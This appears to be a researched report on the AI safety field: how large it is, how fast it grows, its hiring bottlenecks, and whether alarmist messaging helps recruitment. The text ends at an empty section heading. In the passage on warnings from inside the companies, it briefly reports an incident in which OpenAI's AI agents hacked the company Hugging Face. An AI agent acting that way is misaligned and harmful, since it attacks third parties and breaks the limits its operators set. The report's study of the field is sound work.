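# The shortage of AI safety researchers, the case for expanding the field, and the effect of calm and alarmist messages on recruitment

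## The AI safety field and the two disputes about its growth

AI safety is the effort to prevent serious harm from artificial intelligence (AI) systems. It includes experiments on AI models, work on the laws that govern them, and some philosophy about what far more capable systems might do. Most people who describe their work as AI safety worry chiefly about catastrophes, such as an AI system escaping human control or helping a terrorist build a biological weapon. The field is small compared with the AI industry. Its members and donors have said for years that it is too small, and they have spent heavily on recruiting and training more people.

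That effort has produced two disputes. The first is over whether the field has too few people and whether recruiting more would solve the problem. The second is over the tone of the field's public messages, because some of its best-known members warn of human extinction and it is unclear whether such warnings attract capable recruits or deter them.

### The branches of the field

Technical AI safety is research on making AI systems reliable, understandable and aligned with what people intend. One researcher may measure whether a model can give useful instructions for making a poison. Another may work on interpretability, which means tracing the computations inside a model. A third may study how to supervise a model that knows more than its supervisor. Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025), in *What Is AI Safety?*, describe one proposed method, in which two copies of a model debate an answer in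 front of a person who could not have checked it alone but may be able to tell whether it held up against the objections.

AI governance is work on the laws, policies, standards and institutions that direct how companies build and use AI. A governance researcher might draft a licensing rule for models trained with more than a set amount of computing power. Field-building means recruiting, training, funding and connecting people. The EA Forum's *Building the field of AI safety* defines it as growing, shaping or otherwise improving AI safety "as an intellectual community". A field-builder might run a fellowship, which pays newcomers to do research under a mentor, and may never write a paper. 80,000 Hours' careers guide *How to use your career to mitigate AI risk* lists technical research, governance and field-building as separate paths. The distinction matters when discussing a shortage because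 a lawyer cannot fill a vacancy for an interpretability researcher.

Safety research is hard to separate in practice from capabilities research, which makes AI systems more powerful, although the two are supposed to be distinct. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people rate a model's outputs and the model is trained to produce more of the kind they prefer, began partly as a safety technique. *A genealogy of AI safety*, a 2026 history based on a table of 323 events, counts 25 papers on RLHF in 2021 and 1,777 in 2025, by which time it was standard practice across machine learning. Somebody who improves RLHF today may be making a model safer, more useful to customers, or both.

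### Where the field ends

The field's outer boundary is harder to define. The philosophers Harding and Kirk-Giannini start from what they call the Safety Conception, under which a research project belongs to AI safety if and only if it aims to prevent or reduce harm from AI systems. By that rule, a study of racial bias in a hiring algorithm counts as much as a study of rogue superintelligence. Many safety researchers would probably say they accept this, but Harding and Kirk-Giannini argue that in practice researchers often follow the Catastrophic Conception, under which the field deals only or mainly with large-scale disasters from future systems. Their evidence comes from mission statements and influential papers, including a 2021 definition with "emphasis on long-term and long-tail risks". They also describe an Engineering Conception, which admits only work that uses the methods of safety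 engineering and would exclude, for example, philosophical work on whether intelligent agents in general tend to seek power.

They argue for the broad rule partly because present and future harms can share causes and call for the same research. Interpretability bears on today's chatbots as much as on any future superintelligence, and a language model's hate speech and bomb instructions both come from the text it learned from. A definition tied to future catastrophe would split such work, counting only some of it as safety. Their other arguments are practical. If funders and policymakers listen only to experts on catastrophe, they will miss other ways to reduce harm. And if two papers had much the same experiments, only the one framed around future systems would count as safety, which rewards people who already share the worldview.

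One worry is that work on extinction would lose out in such a wide field. Harding and Kirk-Giannini reply that it would lose only its automatic priority, and would still take priority wherever it reduced more harm than the alternatives. That seems right for an ideal funder, who ranks every project by the harm it prevents. But the practical half of their argument compares this ideal funder with funders who must ignore some projects, and the ideal funder is very unlikely to do worse. Real donors cannot compare the harms of bias and extinction with much confidence, and a donor who specialises may do better than one who tries to compare them.

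Researchers currently sort themselves into two camps, AI safety and AI ethics, with the ethics camp devoted to present harms such as bias. Roytburg and Miller, in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, examined 6,442 papers from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025 and found that over 80% of collaborations stayed inside one camp. They used keywords to class 2,874 papers as purely safety and 2,959 as purely ethics. *Whose Safety?* (2026), which sorted papers differently, counted 2,182 safety papers and 4,226 ethics papers. Treating the two camps as one field would therefore double the safety field's output of papers by the first count, or nearly triple it by the second, without any new recruits.

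Safety papers cover a narrower range of topics than the field's public case would suggest. *Whose Safety?* found that 72% of them cover interpretability, red-teaming (deliberate attacks on a model to find its flaws) or alignment training, and that catastrophic risk hardly appears. Researchers who fear catastrophe may study it through today's models without mentioning it in their conference papers. Many also publish on web forums, which a count of conference papers would miss. Those reasons are less able to explain why only about 1% of the safety papers study people. *Studying People to Study AI* (2026), based on a survey of 93 researchers and interviews with 17, found that technical researchers were more likely to undervalue methods for studying people and collaborated less often across disciplines, so the field may not have noticed if it lacks social scientists.

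### From one institute to a public cause

Eliezer Yudkowsky founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, later renamed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), with Brian and Sabine Atkins in 2000. Its aim was to hasten the arrival of smarter-than-human AI. According to MIRI's own history, Yudkowsky realised within about three years that aligning such a system with human values would be a problem, and the institute turned to that problem instead. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute opened at Oxford in 2005. Much of the early work was writing. Open Philanthropy, a foundation that later became the field's main donor, understood that MIRI had spent several years mostly describing and communicating the problem. Yudkowsky's blog posts on reasoning, morality and AI led to LessWrong, a forum that many alignment researchers still use.

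Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) brought the argument to a much wider audience. In January 2015 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, held a conference in Puerto Rico that produced an open letter, and large-scale philanthropic funding began the same year. According to *A genealogy of AI safety*, Open Philanthropy's annual spending on technical safety rose from $1.19 million in 2015 to $43.2 million in 2017. The 2017 total included a single $30 million grant to OpenAI, now one of the companies whose models worry safety researchers.

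OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022, and Britain and the United States set up safety institutes the next year. Grants for governance work rose from $0.4 million in 2018 to $18.4 million in 2023. The same dataset lists 24 new organisations in 2024, more than in any other year, though its author warns that recent years look busier partly because the data collection was more thorough. The field lost a large new donor when the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed in November 2022, and the Future of Humanity Institute closed in 2024. MIRI lost hope that research would succeed in time, moved much of its effort to warning the public, and now calls for a halt to AI development.

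By September 2026, warnings were also coming from inside the companies. In *Why are the people building the most powerful AI so worried about...*, Huo (2026) reported for NPR that some researchers feared the industry was racing ahead while safety measures lagged. The report followed a resignation at Anthropic and an incident in which OpenAI's AI agents hacked the company Hugging Face.

The main actors are now these:

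- Frontier labs, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, build the most advanced models and do a growing share of the research on making them safe.
- Government institutes, such as Britain's AI Security Institute, study and test advanced models for the state.
- Universities train researchers and house centres such as the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley, but cannot match the labs' computing power or pay.
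- Independent nonprofits, among them METR, Apollo Research and Redwood Research, study models from outside the companies.
- Funders support most of the nonprofits and training programmes; Open Philanthropy, which renamed itself Coefficient Giving in November 2025, is the best known.
- Effective altruism, a philanthropic movement that looks for the causes where money or work does most good, took up AI risk early and has close ties to the field's donors.

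The same people move among several of these. *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, published by the news site Transformer, describes funders and researchers who work in the same few buildings and sometimes live with or date one another. Transformer's own main funder is Coefficient Giving. Alex Altair, an independent researcher who had recently vetted applicants for a new team, told the site that it was much easier to take someone he already knew than a stranger from the internet. A field that hires this way can feel short of people even when many outsiders are trying to join.

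### Whether there are too few people

Beth Barnes, who left OpenAI and founded METR to measure what AI models can do, says she wants to make the organisation many times larger and can raise the money, but cannot find the staff. 金融界's *年薪50万美元都招不到人，AI安全行业陷入人才短缺困境* (2026), a Chinese account of a Business Insider report, puts METR's team at 35 and its top advertised salary at $503,000. If Barnes is right, people are METR's binding constraint, the resource whose increase would raise its output most. *How much technical talent is there?* (2026) identifies the same constraint in AI safety generally, and tests whether IT consulting firms could supply the missing engineers.

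Yet applicants are plentiful. Transformer reports that applications to MATS, a programme that pairs early-career researchers with mentors, grew about twentyfold in three years, and that MATS is now almost as hard to get into as Harvard. Naomi Saphra, an interpretability researcher at Harvard, says that academia is "not hurting for students". The field can have too few researchers and many applicants at once if the applicants lack the skills employers want, or if too few people are able to teach them. In either case, recruiting more beginners would mainly add to the number of applicants without places. Frazier (2026), in *Why We Opted Not to Work at the AI Labs*, warns that AI companies are also drawing professors and students out of universities, and that society may lose the expertise it needs to govern what those companies build.

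The case for recruiting anyway has relied on neglectedness, which means how few resources a problem receives relative to its importance. People who join a small field can each achieve more because more of the easy work remains. In Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Dr. Nick Bostrom* (2015), Bostrom made an argument of this kind to the organization, which later became the field's main donor. He said that adding 100 talented people to AI safety and 100 to AI development would have a substantially good net effect on existential risk (the risk of human extinction, or of a permanent loss of humanity's prospects), even if faster AI were bad in itself, because safety was by far the smaller field. If safety had 100 people and development had 10,000, for example, the newcomers would double the first field and enlarge the second by 1%.

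The argument holds only if proportional growth is what matters and the newcomers can do useful work. A lack of mentors would make it doubtful that they could. Bostrom himself wanted people who would bring new ideas, and saw less use in AI researchers who relabelled their existing work as safety.

Counterfactual impact is the difference between what happened and what would have happened without the person or programme. A fellowship changes little if its graduates would have entered the field anyway, and a nonprofit that hires a researcher away from another nonprofit has mostly moved the vacancy to that other nonprofit.

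### Whether alarm helps

In this report, a warning is any public statement that AI may cause serious harm. An alarmist warning leads with catastrophe, urgency and fear. "Alarmist" describes how the warning is presented, so an alarmist warning may still be true. A calm warning leads with evidence, uncertainty and useful work that people could do, even when the danger is grave.

The field's history offers anecdotes for both sides. According to Transformer, many of today's most prominent researchers say Yudkowsky's writings on existential risk, along with a piece of Harry Potter fan fiction, shaped their decision to join. David Krueger, an AI professor at the University of Montreal, says that until quite recently most academics dismissed the same community as "very fringe". Saphra likens their suspicion to what one feels about a person "trying to recruit you to their religion". The people who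 were persuaded are easy to find because they stayed in the field, but nobody keeps a record of the professors who were put off. It is also unclear how much of the attraction was alarm, since Yudkowsky wrote a great deal about how to reason, which may have drawn people in just as much.

Other listeners see company leaders' warnings as salesmanship. Transformer accuses the leaders of "safety-washing", which means calling their own products potentially catastrophic and then presenting themselves as the responsible people to build them. A student who took such a warning seriously might well apply to the company.

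### Why the second dispute depends on the first

Whether a frightening message helps depends on which people the field lacks. Suppose an alarming book prompts a thousand students to apply for fellowships and convinces ten senior professors that the subject isn't serious. If the fellowships have empty places, the gain outweighs the loss. If they turn most applicants away because they have too few supervisors, the book has added more applicants and driven away ten potential supervisors.

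Senior scientists have reputations to protect, so solid results and well-posed problems probably matter more to them than a forecast of doom. Tone may not be the only problem, though. Krueger has written that certain claims on LessWrong lead established researchers to place its users on "mount stupid", the point at which people know least and feel most certain. A calmer tone would not address that complaint, which is about overconfidence.

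A shortage of political support differs from a shortage of staff because people can give support without changing jobs. MIRI, for example, wants AI development to stop, and a worried voter can help by calling a legislator. But political success would increase the demand for staff. Irwin (2026), in *Independent AI auditors have a recruitment problem*, describes a bill before the Massachusetts legislature that would require yearly audits of AI companies' compliance with their safety practices, and independent evaluations of catastrophic risk roughly every four months. Irwin reports that too few people have the right skills to do this work. If a campaign frightened the public into backing such laws, the field would be shorter of experienced people than before, at least until somebody had trained the auditors.

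## How many people work on AI safety

About 1,100 people worked on AI safety in 2025, according to the most detailed count of the field so far. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025*, by Stephen McAleese (2025), estimates that roughly 600 did technical research and 500 did non-technical work (policy, governance and advocacy). McAleese counts in full-time equivalents (FTEs), so two people who each spend half their week on safety count as one. He had estimated 300 technical and 100 non-technical FTEs in 2022, which would mean that the field nearly tripled in three years. However, the 2025 total is probably too low, and part of the apparent growth seems to come from a broader definition of who works in the field.

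### How McAleese counted

McAleese listed organisations and made what he calls "an intuitive guess" at the number of full-time equivalents (FTEs) at each, based on its team page, LinkedIn and its people's publications. He included only teams that work on safety full-time. For large companies, where the team page didn't help, he estimated how many people had probably produced the published research.

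His technical list has 70 organisations and 629 FTEs. Three had closed by 2025: the Future of Humanity Institute, a research group at New York University, and MIRI, which is also on the non-technical list as an advocacy group. Without their 25 FTEs the total is 604, which is where the "about 600" comes from. Most of the organisations are tiny. Only eight have 20 or more technical FTEs, and the largest are Britain's AI Security Institute with 50, Anthropic with 40 and METR with 31.

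The non-technical figure is rougher. McAleese's text gives 49 organisations and 500 FTEs, while the table below it lists 45 and 489. The largest entries are the European AI Office (50) and the Centre for the Governance of AI (40), but the list also includes the protest group PauseAI and broad research institutes such as the Ada Lovelace Institute.

Any single entry could be quite inaccurate. An early version of the technical table listed Apart Research, a nonprofit that runs research hackathons, twice, once with 10 FTEs and once with 40. A reader pointed this out, and the corrected table lists it once, with 30. Still, earlier estimates were less precise. In 2022, 80,000 Hours estimated that about 300 people were working to reduce existential risk from AI, with a 90% confidence interval from 100 to 1,500.

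### What the count misses

The method works best for small organisations that show their staff on a website. McAleese's 31 for METR is close to the team of 35 in the 2026 press report on its hiring troubles. The method works less well for government bodies and companies. The AI Security Institute now advertises "over 100 technical staff", twice McAleese's figure, and DSIT, the British government department that runs it, gives the same number in its annual report for 2025 to 2026. Hiring since McAleese's count may explain some of the difference. The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) reports that the institute has roughly 100 employees in all, which is hard to reconcile with over 100 technical staff, since the institute also has policy, operations and strategy teams.

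Estimates differ more for the frontier labs. McAleese counts 40 technical safety staff at Anthropic, 30 at Google DeepMind and 15 at OpenAI, or 85 in all, though one reader told him that DeepMind's team was already above 40. In March 2026 the Bloomberg columnist Parmy Olson wrote in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don't* that the people focused on making AI safe "might fit on a single transatlantic flight". Mentat's summary of the column, *Safety's rounding error*, gives a total of about 373 full-time safety staff at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI, with roughly 200 at OpenAI and two or three at xAI. Olson wanted to show how few they are, but even without xAI her total is more than four times McAleese's.

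Much of that difference probably comes from differing definitions. As Mentat points out, the column doesn't define "safety role", and alignment research, red-teaming, policy and trust-and-safety work (which includes dealing with abusive users) are different jobs. McAleese was looking for full-time safety researchers, and he admits he may have missed many lab staff who do safety research some of the time.

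But if Olson's figure is right for technical staff, replacing 85 with 370 for the three labs and 50 with 100 for the British institute raises the technical count from 604 to about 940. Correcting these four of the 67 entries increases the count by 56%.

A reader of McAleese's 2025 count had reached a similar conclusion by comparing it with McAleese's 2022 count. In 2022 McAleese estimated that fewer than 50 technical researchers were working in 2016, but in 2025 he put the number for that year above 100. Each count may find people who had been doing safety work unnoticed for years. If so, the reader suggested, the true number was 50 to 100% higher than the 2025 figure, or between 900 and 1,200.

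McAleese replied that he had added organisations, which fits the reader's theory, but that he had also changed an assumption. In 2022 he assumed that every organisation began with one person and grew steadily to its current size. In 2025 he assumed that each had always had its current number of staff, so he counted 30 people at DeepMind in every year from 2010. That change would raise the figure for 2016 even if he had missed nobody. The upward revisions are therefore weak evidence of an undercount, and the staff numbers from the labs and the British institute are better evidence.

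University researchers are harder to count. McAleese's estimate omits professors who spend half the year on new alignment methods and half on ordinary language-model benchmarks, as well as those who work on safety full-time in departments that never use the word. A researcher at the Center for Human-Compatible AI said that many of his academic colleagues fit one of these descriptions, that Chinese groups were missing, and that his own centre had about 18 technical FTEs, while McAleese counted 10. Conference papers also suggest that the estimate is too low, since the 2,874 purely safety papers that Roytburg and Miller found would be a large output for a few hundred people.

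Counting everyone who contributes would give a much larger number. The wiki page *Safety Research & Resources* attributes to 80,000 Hours an estimate of "several thousand people" working on major AI risks, including lab and university researchers. This can be consistent with McAleese's 1,100, because a thousand academics who each spend a fifth of their time on safety add up to only 200 FTEs.

Other entries may overcount. McAleese lists the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence with 25 non-technical FTEs, but a member of the centre guessed that about a quarter of its work concerned the governance of very advanced AI. The rest covers ethics and the humanities. Whether that work counts as AI safety depends on the definition, which Harding and Kirk-Giannini describe as disputed. Under the Catastrophic Conception, the non-technical total would be much lower. McAleese's count seems to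 be the latest for the whole field. Based on it and later staff figures, a reasonable guess is that around 1,000 people were doing technical safety work full-time by early 2026, with a few hundred more in governance and advocacy.

### How fast the field is growing

McAleese fitted an exponential curve to his figures for technical FTEs from 2010 to 2025 and found growth of 21% a year, which doubles the number about every three and a half years. The number of technical organisations grew by 24% a year. He gives about 30% a year for non-technical work, but that figure comes from a straight-line model, which adds the same number of people every year. Percentage growth in such a model falls over time, so 30% can be at most an average.

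The 21% growth rate is less reliable than it looks because it assumes that every organisation has always had its current number of staff. Only new organisations therefore add to the measured growth, and one that triples in size adds nothing. Organisations founded since the start of 2023 account for 243 of the 604 technical FTEs, but hiring at existing organisations such as Anthropic also matters a great deal, and the rate leaves it out.

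One reader who was around in 2015 would have guessed that at most 30 people were then doing research on existential risk from AI. McAleese agreed that his model's figure of about 50 was too high. Growth from 30 people to 604 in ten years would be 35% a year, though the 604 include people whose work has little to do with extinction. Lists compiled in 2025 also tend to omit groups that opened and closed years before, which makes the early field look smaller than it was. Even so, 21% a year could easily be too low.

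The non-technical growth, from 100 FTEs to 500, is more doubtful and probably overstated. Of the 489 FTEs in the table, 294 belong to organisations that already existed in 2022, when McAleese counted only 100 non-technical people. Either those organisations roughly tripled their relevant staff in three years or he now counts more of the people who were already there. Some growth did occur, as new bodies such as the European AI Office appeared and the number of researchers who tag themselves "AI governance" on Google Scholar rose from 45 to over 300.

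### Safety staff beside capabilities staff

Advocates of expansion usually care more about the field's size relative to the rest of AI than about its absolute size. That ratio depends heavily on which other workers are counted. According to Mentat, the four labs have more than 11,000 employees. Olson's 373 safety staff are 3.4% of that total, but not all the other employees are capabilities researchers. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, found that sales and related jobs made up 31% of Anthropic's open roles and 28% of OpenAI's. If 30% of the 11,000 worked in sales, safety staff would still be only 4.8% of the rest.

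Safety researchers make up a far smaller share of the whole AI industry. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, estimated that the United States had about 519,000 AI development workers in March 2026. It counted people who design, train, fine-tune, scale or deploy AI systems, but not the much larger group who only use AI tools in other jobs. McAleese's 604 come to about one for every 860 of these workers, though his count is worldwide and CSET's covers only the United States. CSET's total also includes people who do very little to bring superintelligence closer, such as an engineer who fine-tunes a chatbot for an insurance company. McAleese would count only people who advance the state of the art as capabilities researchers. The labs' staff are the better comparison for concerns about frontier models, while CSET's figure is more relevant to concerns about careless use of AI across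 the economy.

The ratio of safety to capabilities staff can fall even while the safety field grows quickly. If 600 technical safety staff grew by McAleese's 21% a year, there would be about 1,560 after five years (600 × 1.21⁵), or 2.6 times as many. If capabilities staff grew by an assumed 35% a year, their number would multiply by about 4.5 (1.35⁵). The ratio would then fall by about 42%, to (1.21 ÷ 1.35)⁵ of its starting value. At these rates, a company that began with 6 safety researchers for every 100 capabilities researchers would end with about 3.5 per 100, even though it had hired more safety researchers every year.

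The 35% is an assumption, the middle of a range of 30 to 40% suggested by a reader of McAleese's post. The reader pointed to OpenAI, which grew from about 300 employees in 2021 to about 3,000, and to the number of machine-learning papers, which had roughly doubled every two years. Neither is a count of capabilities researchers, since OpenAI's total includes its sales staff and the papers include safety papers. In CSET's job data, the 331,445 American postings for AI development jobs in 2025 were about a fifth of all such postings since 2010, which suggests that demand is rising fast. At 30% growth the ratio would fall by 30% over the five years, and at 40% it would fall by 52%. If safety staff also grow by 35% a year, the rate implied by the guess of 30 people in 2015, the ratio would not fall.

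### Comparisons with other projects

When readers remarked on how small the field was, McAleese replied with the sizes of other technical projects. He got the numbers from ChatGPT with web search, so they are rough.

| Project | Approximate number of people |
|---|---|
| Newton's law of gravitation | 1 |
| Pfizer-BioNTech vaccine | 2,000 researchers, plus 3,000 in manufacturing and logistics |
| ITER fusion experiment | 2,000 engineers and scientists, 5,000 FTEs in all |
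| Human Genome Project | 3,000 researchers at about 20 centres |
| CERN and its Large Hadron Collider | 3,000 researchers on site, 15,000 collaborators elsewhere |
| Apollo programme | 400,000 |

McAleese concluded that a few thousand talented and focused people can make progress on a major technical problem. On that view, technical AI safety, with 600 or even 1,000 people, is a few times too small, and a few more years of growth would fix the shortage. Another reader thought a few thousand was a poor target even if it might be enough, because having too few people is much worse than having too many.

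Comparisons with other large scientific projects are limited evidence of how many researchers AI safety needs. The Human Genome Project had a clear end point, and its centres could divide the work by sequencing different stretches of DNA. CERN needed people to build and run the machine its researchers share. Nobody knows how to divide the problem of controlling a system more intelligent than its makers, or what finishing it would look like. The totals may also measure different things. The genome project's 3,000 researchers could be everyone who took part over thirteen years, whereas McAleese's 604 are full-time equivalents (FTEs) in a single year. Even the right number of people wouldn't guarantee success. ITER has 2,000 engineers and scientists and has been going since 2006 without producing fusion power.

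AI safety looks even smaller next to climate work, but climate scientists would be a fairer comparison than the whole climate workforce. One reader cited 690,900 full-time-equivalent green jobs in Britain in 2023 and 16.2 million renewable energy jobs worldwide. Most people in these jobs build, install or maintain things. A fitter who puts solar panels on a roof is applying an existing solution. The nearest equivalent in AI would be an engineer who adds a known safeguard to a company's chatbot, and McAleese doesn't count such engineers.

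Even a perfect comparison of the numbers of safety and capabilities researchers could not show a shortage of safety researchers. A shortage means that more people would get useful work done that nobody is doing now, and the need for safety researchers doesn't have to rise in step with the number of capabilities researchers. If one team finds a reliable way to detect deception in language models, every lab can copy it, however many engineers the lab has. But each new model needs its own tests, so a lab that releases twice as many models needs roughly twice as much testing. A falling ratio of safety to capabilities researchers is more worrying for testing.

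A headcount also treats everyone as equally productive. Under Price's law, a rule of thumb about scientific publishing, half of a field's work comes from the square root of its number of contributors. If that held here, about 25 of the 604 would do half of the technical research, and losing five of them could matter more than gaining fifty beginners. AI makes headcount an even worse measure of how much research gets done. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* reports that AI systems have begun to automate more of the work of building their successors, and proposes tracking how much AI research and development is done by AI itself. If safety research is harder to automate than capabilities research, it could fall behind even if the ratio of staff stays the same. If it is easier to automate, a small team could do far more than its size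 suggests.

The low ratios make it plausible that important safety work is going undone. Showing that the field is short of people would require evidence that employers have useful work and money to pay for it but cannot find anyone able to do it.

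## What kinds of people employers cannot find

METR comes closest to meeting that test, because Barnes can raise the money for more staff but cannot find them. Her colleague Neev Parikh told Business Insider in August 2026 that the lack of people already limited which questions METR could study, especially questions about how models reason internally. According to 金融界, he would be very happy if the field had ten times as many people.

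METR pays well. Its March job advert, *Member of Technical Staff* (2026), lists a minimum salary of $285,548. A similar advert, *Member of Technical Staff, Research*, lists $250,000 to $450,000, and much more for exceptional researchers. But anyone who can do this work could probably get a job at a frontier lab too. METR's president, Chris Painter, says that METR pays about as much as the companies but gives no shares, and at a fast-growing company the shares could easily be worth more than the salary.

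METR is also selective. Candidates may face a coding screen, take-home tests, several interviews and a work trial of about two days, according to METR's *Careers* page. Better training would help if the main problem is that candidates fail these tests, but only money or a stronger sense of mission would help if it is that they turn down offers. Some employers, such as Britain's AI Security Institute, do seem able to grow.

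### Rejecting thousands and still having vacancies

*Talent Constraints in AI Safety*, a May 2026 review of the hiring evidence, reports that many AI safety fellowships accept fewer than 3% of their applicants, a figure from its author's unpublished research. Even so, the review predicts that 2,000 to 2,500 people will finish fellowships in 2026, about twice the number McAleese counted in the whole field a year earlier.

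A person's chance of getting a place is better than 3%, because people apply to several programmes. If every fellowship accepted 3% of applications, 2,000 fellows would come from about 67,000 applications. If each person sent five, there would be about 13,000 applicants, and 15% of them would get a place. The programmes would still turn away more than 11,000 people.

Many of these programmes also leave places empty. If their selectors judge applicants correctly, most applicants are not good enough, and more applicants of the same kind would add little. But the review suggests that selectors miss many promising people. Some fellowships receive thousands of applications for each cohort, so reviewers have very little time for each, and even the best assessments correlate only moderately with later job performance.

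A programme that admits so few applicants will miss many good ones if its selection scores correlate only moderately with later performance. If the correlation were 0.5 and both measures followed a bell curve, a programme that admitted the top 3% by score would get only about a fifth of the people who would have been in the top 3% by performance. Its staff might never notice, because the average fellow would still perform better than about 87% of all applicants.

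Some people who just miss a place on one programme would suit another. Astra and MATS, for example, look alike but can have different admission criteria. The review proposes that fellowships tell strong candidates how close they came, share their details with other employers (with permission), and let them go straight to interviews elsewhere. This would be cheap and would probably fill some of the empty places, but it would do little for fellows who finish a programme and then cannot find a job.

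### Too few people to supervise newcomers

In late 2025, John Teichman of MATS Research, which runs the MATS fellowship, interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders from AI labs, nonprofits, safety companies, think tanks, foundations and government bodies. Technical organisations most lacked senior people who could supervise others. A senior researcher can supervise only a few juniors well, so an organisation may have money for ten more people but nobody to manage them. It then hires only people who need very little supervision, can set their own research agenda and can contribute straight away. Most people like that are already senior, so this increases competition for the senior people employers already lack.

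Some invented numbers show how tight this limit could be. Suppose the field has 200 senior staff and each can supervise three newcomers. They could take at most 600 people, which is 30% of 2,000 fellows or 24% of 2,500. The real share would be lower because many of the senior staff would already be supervising someone. If the fellowships doubled their output from 2,000 to 4,000, the same 600 places would cover only 15% of fellows, whereas adding 20 senior staff would create 60 more places.

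Fellowships also take up supervisors' time. If each of the 2,000 fellows needed a supervisor for three months, they would fill the equivalent of 500 of the 600 places for the whole year. The true figure is probably lower, since a mentor may give a fellow less time than a manager gives an employee, and some mentors work outside the organisations that are hiring. Still, senior researchers who mentor fellows have less time for their own organisation's new staff.

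The limit on supervision should ease as newcomers become senior. If one in ten of the 600 newcomers could supervise others after three years, each year's intake would eventually add 60 supervisors, who could take on 180 more people. An employer that hires only people who need no supervision gets more done this year but doesn't help train new supervisors.

Scarce supervision also makes employers afraid of hiring the wrong person. Teichman's interviewees put most trust in having worked with a candidate, or in a strong recommendation from a colleague whose standards they knew. They gave less weight to credentials, interviews and even publications, and very little to ordinary academic references, because "every professor says their students are brilliant". A fellowship therefore gives a newcomer a supervisor who can vouch for them, as well as any training. Without one, a capable stranger faces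 the difficulty Altair described when he preferred someone he already knew.

Employers disagreed on how to improve this. Some found three-month fellowship projects too short to tell who could work independently. Others wanted four-week trials, which would produce less research but let them screen four or five times as many people. Teichman suggests that mentors fill in a standard evaluation of each fellow's judgement, speed, communication and independence. That could help fellows whom employers don't already know, if employers trusted the mentors to be frank.

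### AI tools and the standard expected of newcomers

Coding tools have raised the standard for beginners. In Teichman's interviews, experienced engineers got far more out of AI agents than junior ones did, because they could see when the generated code was badly designed and correct it. Junior engineers often accepted code that somebody had to rewrite later. Employers expected to need fewer junior technical staff within two to five years, and to pay more attention to research taste, meaning the ability to choose promising problems, keep projects to a sensible size and decide what to do first.

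At the time of the interviews, most technical employers still wanted what MATS calls iterators, people who run experiments quickly on an established research agenda. But most of the technical organisations expected connectors, who come up with entirely new approaches, to become more valuable within two years. If that forecast is right, a programme that trains people for today's vacancies may be preparing them for jobs that will soon be scarcer. According to a reply to a reader's question, MATS had not formally checked how well its 2024 report on the same subject had held up, though the report's broad categories still seemed sound.

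The frontier labs have a different problem. They separate research on new safety methods from the job of building those methods into products. An engineer in the second kind of job might have to make a model produce less harmful output without making it worse at coding or following instructions. This work usually requires years of software engineering experience, and according to MATS Research, people can learn it only at a frontier lab. The labs mostly fill these jobs with their own engineers. Some large organisations told Teichman that they had room for more people but could not get approval to hire them, and a larger supply of researchers would not fix that.

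Teichman describes his study as a synthesis of impressions, and it contains no count of vacancies. MATS chose the organisations and interviewed fewer people about governance than about technical work. MATS also depends on donations for training early-career researchers, which gives it a reason to say that employers want more of them. This makes the finding that employers cannot absorb many of them more believable. BlueDot, another training organisation, also found a need for senior researchers. The 2026 review reaches the same conclusion, but it relies heavily on Teichman's interviews, so it adds little independent evidence.

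### Research managers and security specialists

Research managers are among the hardest people to find, according to *Talent Constraints in AI Safety*. They keep projects moving and look after the people working on them, and they don't need to be great researchers. If that is right, the field could supervise more people without finding many more senior scientists. For example, if a manager took over enough administrative work from five senior researchers for each to supervise one more junior researcher, that would create five places.

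Security specialists protect AI companies from hackers and spies who might steal their models. Respondents to a 2023 survey often named them as a group the field particularly needed. A more recent analysis found that nearly half of the AI lab jobs on the 80,000 Hours job board required security skills. This is better than most of the evidence for other roles because it comes from actual vacancies, but 80,000 Hours chooses which jobs to list, so the share among all lab vacancies may differ. Few programmes train people for AI security. The review favours creating more, but warns that AI models' hacking abilities make future demand hard to predict.

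### People who understand both AI and government

Many technically strong candidates for governance jobs don't know which agencies exist, what powers regulators have or how Congress differs from the executive branch. Teichman's interviewees thought that candidates had to learn much of this by working in government, because they could not learn from reading when a proposal has a chance of passing or how to build a relationship with someone who disagrees with them. Experienced officials have the opposite gap and may know nothing about testing a model.

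Location and eligibility requirements reduce the pool of candidates further. Jobs on American policy usually require living in Washington, and jobs on European policy usually require living in Brussels. Some government posts also require citizenship, a security clearance or a degree in law or policy. An excellent candidate in Nairobi might meet none of these requirements. One reader of the 2026 review complained that discussions of talent tend to consider only the United States and Europe, and that the few programmes open to the rest of the world mostly take technical people.

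The evidence on what governance employers want is poor, and the most comprehensive public account is from 2023. Newer but unpublished data suggest a need for people with both technical and policy knowledge, and for experienced political operators. The review found 15 to 20 governance fellowships and gives a guess of several hundred graduates a year across them. At least a few had unfilled places. The review's conclusions about governance are less certain than those about any other part of the field.

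### Senior operations staff

Operations staff handle contracts, payroll, recruitment and the other work that frees researchers to do research. Organisations can usually hire accountants and lawyers from outside the field, but they have much more trouble finding a head of operations or a chief of staff. A vacancy in either role can stop an organisation from growing, and a good head of operations might make it possible to hire several more researchers. The review describes a choice between juniors who care about AI safety and experienced managers who don't.

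Most of this is anecdotal, drawn from five unpublished interviews with operations professionals, some other unpublished data and a few forum posts. The author has also heard that job ads for generalists (operations and field-building staff) can attract hundreds of applicants, almost none of whom the employer wants.

Employers may be causing part of this shortage. The review's author wrote that almost no pools of experienced field-builders exist outside AI safety, apart from people who organise effective altruism groups. A reader found this astounding, pointing out that the environmental movement has been building its field for more than a century and that labour, religious and civil rights groups have thousands of experienced organisers. The author replied that such people exist but are hard to locate, because they have no common professional network and rarely have "fieldbuilding" in their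 job titles.

The reader seems to be right. An employer could contact the Sierra Club's former organisers fairly easily, but employers disagree about whether an outsider would need weeks or years to learn enough about AI safety to be useful. If weeks are enough, the shortage of senior operations staff exists largely because employers don't look outside the field; otherwise, the field has to train these staff itself.

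### Grantmakers

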